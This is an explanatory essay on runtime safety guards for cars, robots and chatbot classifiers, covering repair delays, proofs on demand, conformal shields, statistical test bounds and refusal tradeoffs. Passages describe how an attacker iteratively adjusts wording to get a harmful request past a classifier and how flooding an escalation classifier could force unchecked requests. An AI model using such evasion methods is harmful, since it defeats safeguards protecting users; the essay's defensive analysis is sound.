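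A quick response can also increase false refusals. Suppose a guard refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, and its developers respond to each new attack by adding a small classifier that refuses another 0.02%. After ten attacks, the guard refuses about 0.25%, five times as many as before. Retraining a single classifier on all the examples may avoid this, but developers then have to check that it still catches the old attacks. In the meantime, they can use the small classifier for the latest attack as the first stage of a cascade, where a second check examines the requests it flags. Most of its false alarms then use extra compute instead of causing refusals.

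### What the system does during a repair

Lv and colleagues' fastest repair took 11 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 220 metres. Their method restores the guarantee for later encounters with the obstacle, but something else has to keep the system safe until the repair is finished. The runtime shield from their comparison could do this if it were fast enough.

When the quadcopter in the 2021 study by Herbert and colleagues measured wind outside the assumed limits, it retreated to a smaller region where the old V was well above zero and the old assumptions still held. It stayed there until the new V was ready, which took an average of 207 seconds in the simulation with ten state variables and 0.71 seconds in one with two.

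Retreating works if the change is local, like wind in one corner of a room. It doesn't work on a road that is wet everywhere, because the old V falls even under full braking, however high it starts. The car could instead switch to a second guard that engineers have prepared for very poor grip. If this guard assumes braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A car that is only 40 metres from an obstacle when it detects the rain is outside the smaller safe set, and can only brake at once to reduce the force of the collision.

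Tonkens and colleagues suggest steering towards the nearest state that the partly repaired V classifies as safe. This is reasonable when the robot has room to manoeuvre, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will get there in time.

Chatbots have an easier fallback. Until a new classifier is ready, developers can send every request on the affected topic to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with the requests its classifiers flag. Users with harmless questions on that topic then get worse answers during the repair.

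## What precomputed checks leave uncovered

A guard that needs no repair can still fail to prevent harm, for one of three reasons:

- The offline phase produced no result for the current state. Bak and Tran's safety proof for aircraft, for example, starts at 1,000 ft/s and doesn't apply to slower flight.
- The guard checks a harmful case but passes it, as when a classifier gives a low score to a disguised request for weapons advice.
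- The specification never mentions the harm. The braking rule stops a car before it hits an obstacle, but it allows the car to stop on a railway crossing.

More analysis can supply missing results, better detection can reduce misses, and new rules can cover more harms. Each change usually makes the guard slower, more expensive or more conservative.

### Designing for the worst road

The simplest way to cover more conditions is to assume the worst of them. If the braking car's guard always uses b = 4 m/s², it is sound on wet and dry roads alike. But at 20 m/s it then requires 50 metres of clear road, twice what the car needs when the road is dry. If a bend limits the car's view to 25 metres, the car has to slow to √(2 × 4 × 25), or about 14 m/s (51 km/h), where a dry-road guard would allow 20 m/s. Engineers also have to decide how bad a road to assume, because on ice that allows braking at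 only 1 m/s², the car would need 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

The car could instead store both values and use 8 m/s² only when it detects a dry road. This recovers the lost speed, but safety now depends on the detector. If it mistakes a wet road for a dry one, the guard will pass unsafe commands.

Jäger and colleagues use a similar design for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so the offline phase calculates a separate recoverable region for each narrow range of curvature. This takes about 100 minutes per fallback controller. At runtime, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and accepts a state only if it lies in the region for every curvature within that estimate. This check takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

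The regions cover only the curvatures that engineers chose beforehand. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a robot on a square track met sharp turns that its offline analysis had not covered. It stayed within its safety limit, but there was no proof that it would.

Differences between the model and the real robot leave further states without a valid result. When Jäger and colleagues simulated the equations from their analysis, the guard predicted one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot stayed within a metre of its path in all 4,000 runs despite steering faults. With the same guard, the real robot strayed up to 11.4 metres. Predicting 15 steps ahead kept every deviation below 0.7 metres but also made the fallback take over earlier. They found the 15-step setting by experiment, so the original proof doesn't cover it.

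### Proofs on demand

Engineers can also leave some of the analysis until the system needs it. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, verify a small recoverable region offline and extend it at runtime. In each control cycle, their program does the following:

1. It predicts where the primary controller's command would take the system by the next cycle.
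2. If that state is in the known region, it passes the command.
3. Otherwise, it draws a box around the predicted state and tries to prove that the fallback would keep the system safe from anywhere in the box.
4. If the proof succeeds, it adds the box to the region, along with every state the fallback would pass through from there, and passes the command. If not, the fallback takes over.

The larger region is still sound because, from every added state, the fallback either returns the system to the old region or keeps it within a new set of safe states.

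The main test used a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track and leave the kerbs within two time units of touching them. The fallback steered towards the middle of the track and stopped. With the smallest boxes, the program extended the region 2,945 times and used the fallback 123 times. The extensions therefore avoided about 96% of the switches to the fallback that the known region alone would have required. With boxes four times as wide, the program extended the region only 803 times but used the fallback 268 times, because a larger box is more likely to contain an unsafe state.

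The initial region took about 20 minutes to compute offline on a desktop computer. Checking a command against it takes about 10 milliseconds, and a proof takes up to a second. At one second each, the 2,945 proofs could take 49 minutes, more than twice as long as computing the initial region. Most of them came in the first lap, but later laps still needed about 40 each because the car never returned to exactly the same position.

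A proof that takes a second is far too slow for a car that must decide every tenth of a second. In the simulation, the car could wait for each proof. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that a real system should use the fallback straight away and run the proof in the background. The car may then switch to the fallback needlessly on its first visit to a new state, but not on later visits.

### Shields for uncertain perception

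A shield can list the correct safe actions for every state and still fail if the system misidentifies its current state. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate which of 15 states the aircraft is in, where each state combines one of five sideways positions with one of three headings. If the estimate is wrong, an ordinary shield looks up the list of actions for the wrong state.

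Their shield works with a set of possible states, which it gets from a method called *conformal prediction*. The method needs calibration images that show known states and that the network didn't see in training. In its standard form, it works like this:

1. For each calibration image, a program records the probability that the network gave to the true state.
2. It finds a threshold that about 95% of these probabilities reach. Suppose this is 0.08.
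3. At runtime, the set contains every state to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.08.
4. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

The set contains the true state with at least 95% probability if the new image and the calibration images are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent samples from the same source are exchangeable.

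This guarantee covers the perception of one image, which is much weaker than a guarantee that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. If errors were independent, the chance of every set being correct over 30 images would be 0.95³⁰, or 21%, although a wrong set doesn't always lead to an accident. The images may also stop resembling the calibration data, because the shield affects where the aircraft goes and so what its camera records. Scarbro and colleagues leave guarantees about the safety of single actions and whole journeys to future work.

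They do prove a bound for perfect perception. If the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ, and at least one such action is always available, the total risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 96%, which is of little use.

In the model of the taxiing aircraft, the conformal shield generally made failures less likely than an ordinary shield did. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or more reduced failures further but also enlarged the sets of possible states. The aircraft then got stuck more often, because no action was safe in every state in the set. It completed its task more often than with the ordinary shield at 95% coverage, but less often at the higher settings.

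The size of the shield is another problem. Each class the network can perceive may or may not be in the set, so n classes produce 2ⁿ possible sets. The taxiway's 15 classes give 32,768 sets, and 30 classes would give more than a billion. Scarbro and colleagues suggest building the shield at runtime, only for the sets that occur. This can take little computation, because the system can store the 15 original lists and keep only the actions that appear on every relevant list.

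### What a clean test shows

For a trained guard, the bound that a clean test supports follows from a short calculation. Suppose the guard makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a guard has not failed in n trials, 3/n is an upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence, because a guard with a higher rate would have failed at least once with more than 95% probability. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials.

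*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the failure rate of a model that produces no harmful answers to 520 test prompts. This bound is useful for common failures but not for rare ones. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a test of this size will still find no failures 95% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 prompts.

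Many test sets also contain paraphrases of the same request, and a guard that blocks one will probably block the others. If prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1.1%.

### Why the bound fails against adversaries

The 3/n bound doesn't hold for an attacker, who looks for inputs that fail and learns from each attempt.

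Suppose a harmful request gets past a guard only if 13 features of its wording, such as its language and format, each take the right one of two values. Only one of the 8,192 combinations works, so a test on 3,000 random combinations has a 69% chance of finding no failures. The resulting upper bound on the failure rate, 0.1%, is correct for random wordings. But if an attacker can tell from each response whether a change helped, they can correct one feature at a time and succeed within 14 attempts. They can then reuse the working combination, which gets past the guard 100% of the time.

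cleverhans' *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) makes a related point. The failures that testers find put a lower limit on how often a system fails, whereas a security guarantee needs an upper limit.

Red-teaming is closer to a real attack, but Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial. That trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose a red-teamer breaks 90% of weak guards but only 10% of strong ones. If they fail, the odds that the guard is weak fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). If they instead break 85% of strong guards, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15/0.1). Developers can estimate the red-teamer's success rate against weak guards by including a model with a known weakness, but Kaur finds that almost none report this rate.

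In 2026, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how to find the prompts that get through. Vassilev recommends continual red-teaming and updates to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

### Small error rates at scale

The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested would have refused 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, a hypothetical service with ten million exchanges a day would refuse 5,000 of them. These refusals probably wouldn't be spread evenly. If they all fell on the 1% of exchanges that concern biology or chemistry, the system would refuse one in 20 of those exchanges.

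Such users may leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) cites the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards.

Developers can catch more harmful exchanges by lowering the classifier's threshold, but this also increases refusals of harmless ones. Suppose a system handles about 10 million harmless exchanges and 100 harmful ones a day. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the mean is 0 for harmless exchanges and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 3.29 refuses 0.05% of harmless exchanges and misses 24% of harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 misses only 5% of harmful exchanges, but it refuses 1% of harmless ones, or about 100,000 a day. The lower threshold catches about 19 more harmful exchanges a day,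 with roughly 5,000 extra refusals for each one.

That may be worthwhile if the harm is a biological weapon, but hardly if it is a rude joke. In biology, Anthropic deliberately gives its classifier a safety margin that blocks some content that is very likely harmless.

### Harms outside the specification

Changing the threshold has no effect on harms that the policy leaves out. Even a perfect version of Cunningham and colleagues' weapons classifiers would let through a request for a phishing email, so something else, such as the model's own training, would have to stop it.

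Testing against the specification can't reveal this kind of gap, because the tests use the same definition of failure. Jäger and colleagues' robot, for example, counts as safe whenever it is within a metre of its path. It could run into a pedestrian standing on the path and still pass every test. To find such omissions, developers need evidence from outside the specification, such as accident reports or reviews by people who know the setting.

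Adding a rule has drawbacks. For the robot to avoid pedestrians, its analysis would need at least two more variables for a pedestrian's position. At 100 values each, they would make a stored table 10,000 times larger. For the chatbot, each added topic would cause more false refusals. Some rules would also need new data, since a rule that requires approval can't work on records that omit approvals.

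### Refuse, fall back, escalate or restrict

When engineers know that a case is uncovered, they have four main options. The system can refuse to act, use a fallback that still does part of the job, or pass the case to a more demanding analysis. Engineers can also restrict the operating conditions so that the case shouldn't arise.

| Option | Delay | Lost usefulness | Openness to deliberate overload |
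|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Almost none | The whole task | Low, since a refusal takes little computing |
| Use a fallback | Only the fallback's own running time | Part of the task, such as speed or quality | Moderate, since attackers can trigger it repeatedly and use up its capacity |
| Escalate | Often the longest, up to a second for a proof on demand | Little, if the answer arrives in time | High, since a cheap request can trigger expensive work |
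| Restrict operating conditions | None for each decision | Every use outside the limits, including safe ones | Low, if the system can cheaply recognise excluded cases |

The difference between refusing and falling back can be large. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% for tasks where its safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the fallback lowers performance.

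Escalation preserves the most usefulness but is the easiest to overload. Suppose the invented service sends 5.5% of its ten million daily exchanges, or 550,000, to a larger classifier. An attacker who adds 500,000 exchanges designed to look suspicious increases traffic by only 5% but nearly doubles the larger classifier's work. If the classifier can't keep up, the service has to delay exchanges, refuse them, or pass them unchecked. Passing them unchecked would let the attacker disable the larger classifier for everyone.

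Per-account limits and charges for blocked requests make this harder. When a request is blocked before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in biology, distillation and frontier model development, the categories with its lowest false-alarm rates. This presumably limits how often innocent users pay for requests blocked by mistake.

Restricting the operating conditions avoids this problem but excludes many safe uses. A car that may drive only on dry roads cannot be used on a rainy day, even at low speed. It still needs a fallback in case rain starts during a journey.

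These options work best together. A car can begin a detailed analysis while it is still well inside its safe set, then brake if it reaches the boundary without an answer. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the boundary is 25 metres from the obstacle, so a one-second analysis has to begin at least 45 metres away.
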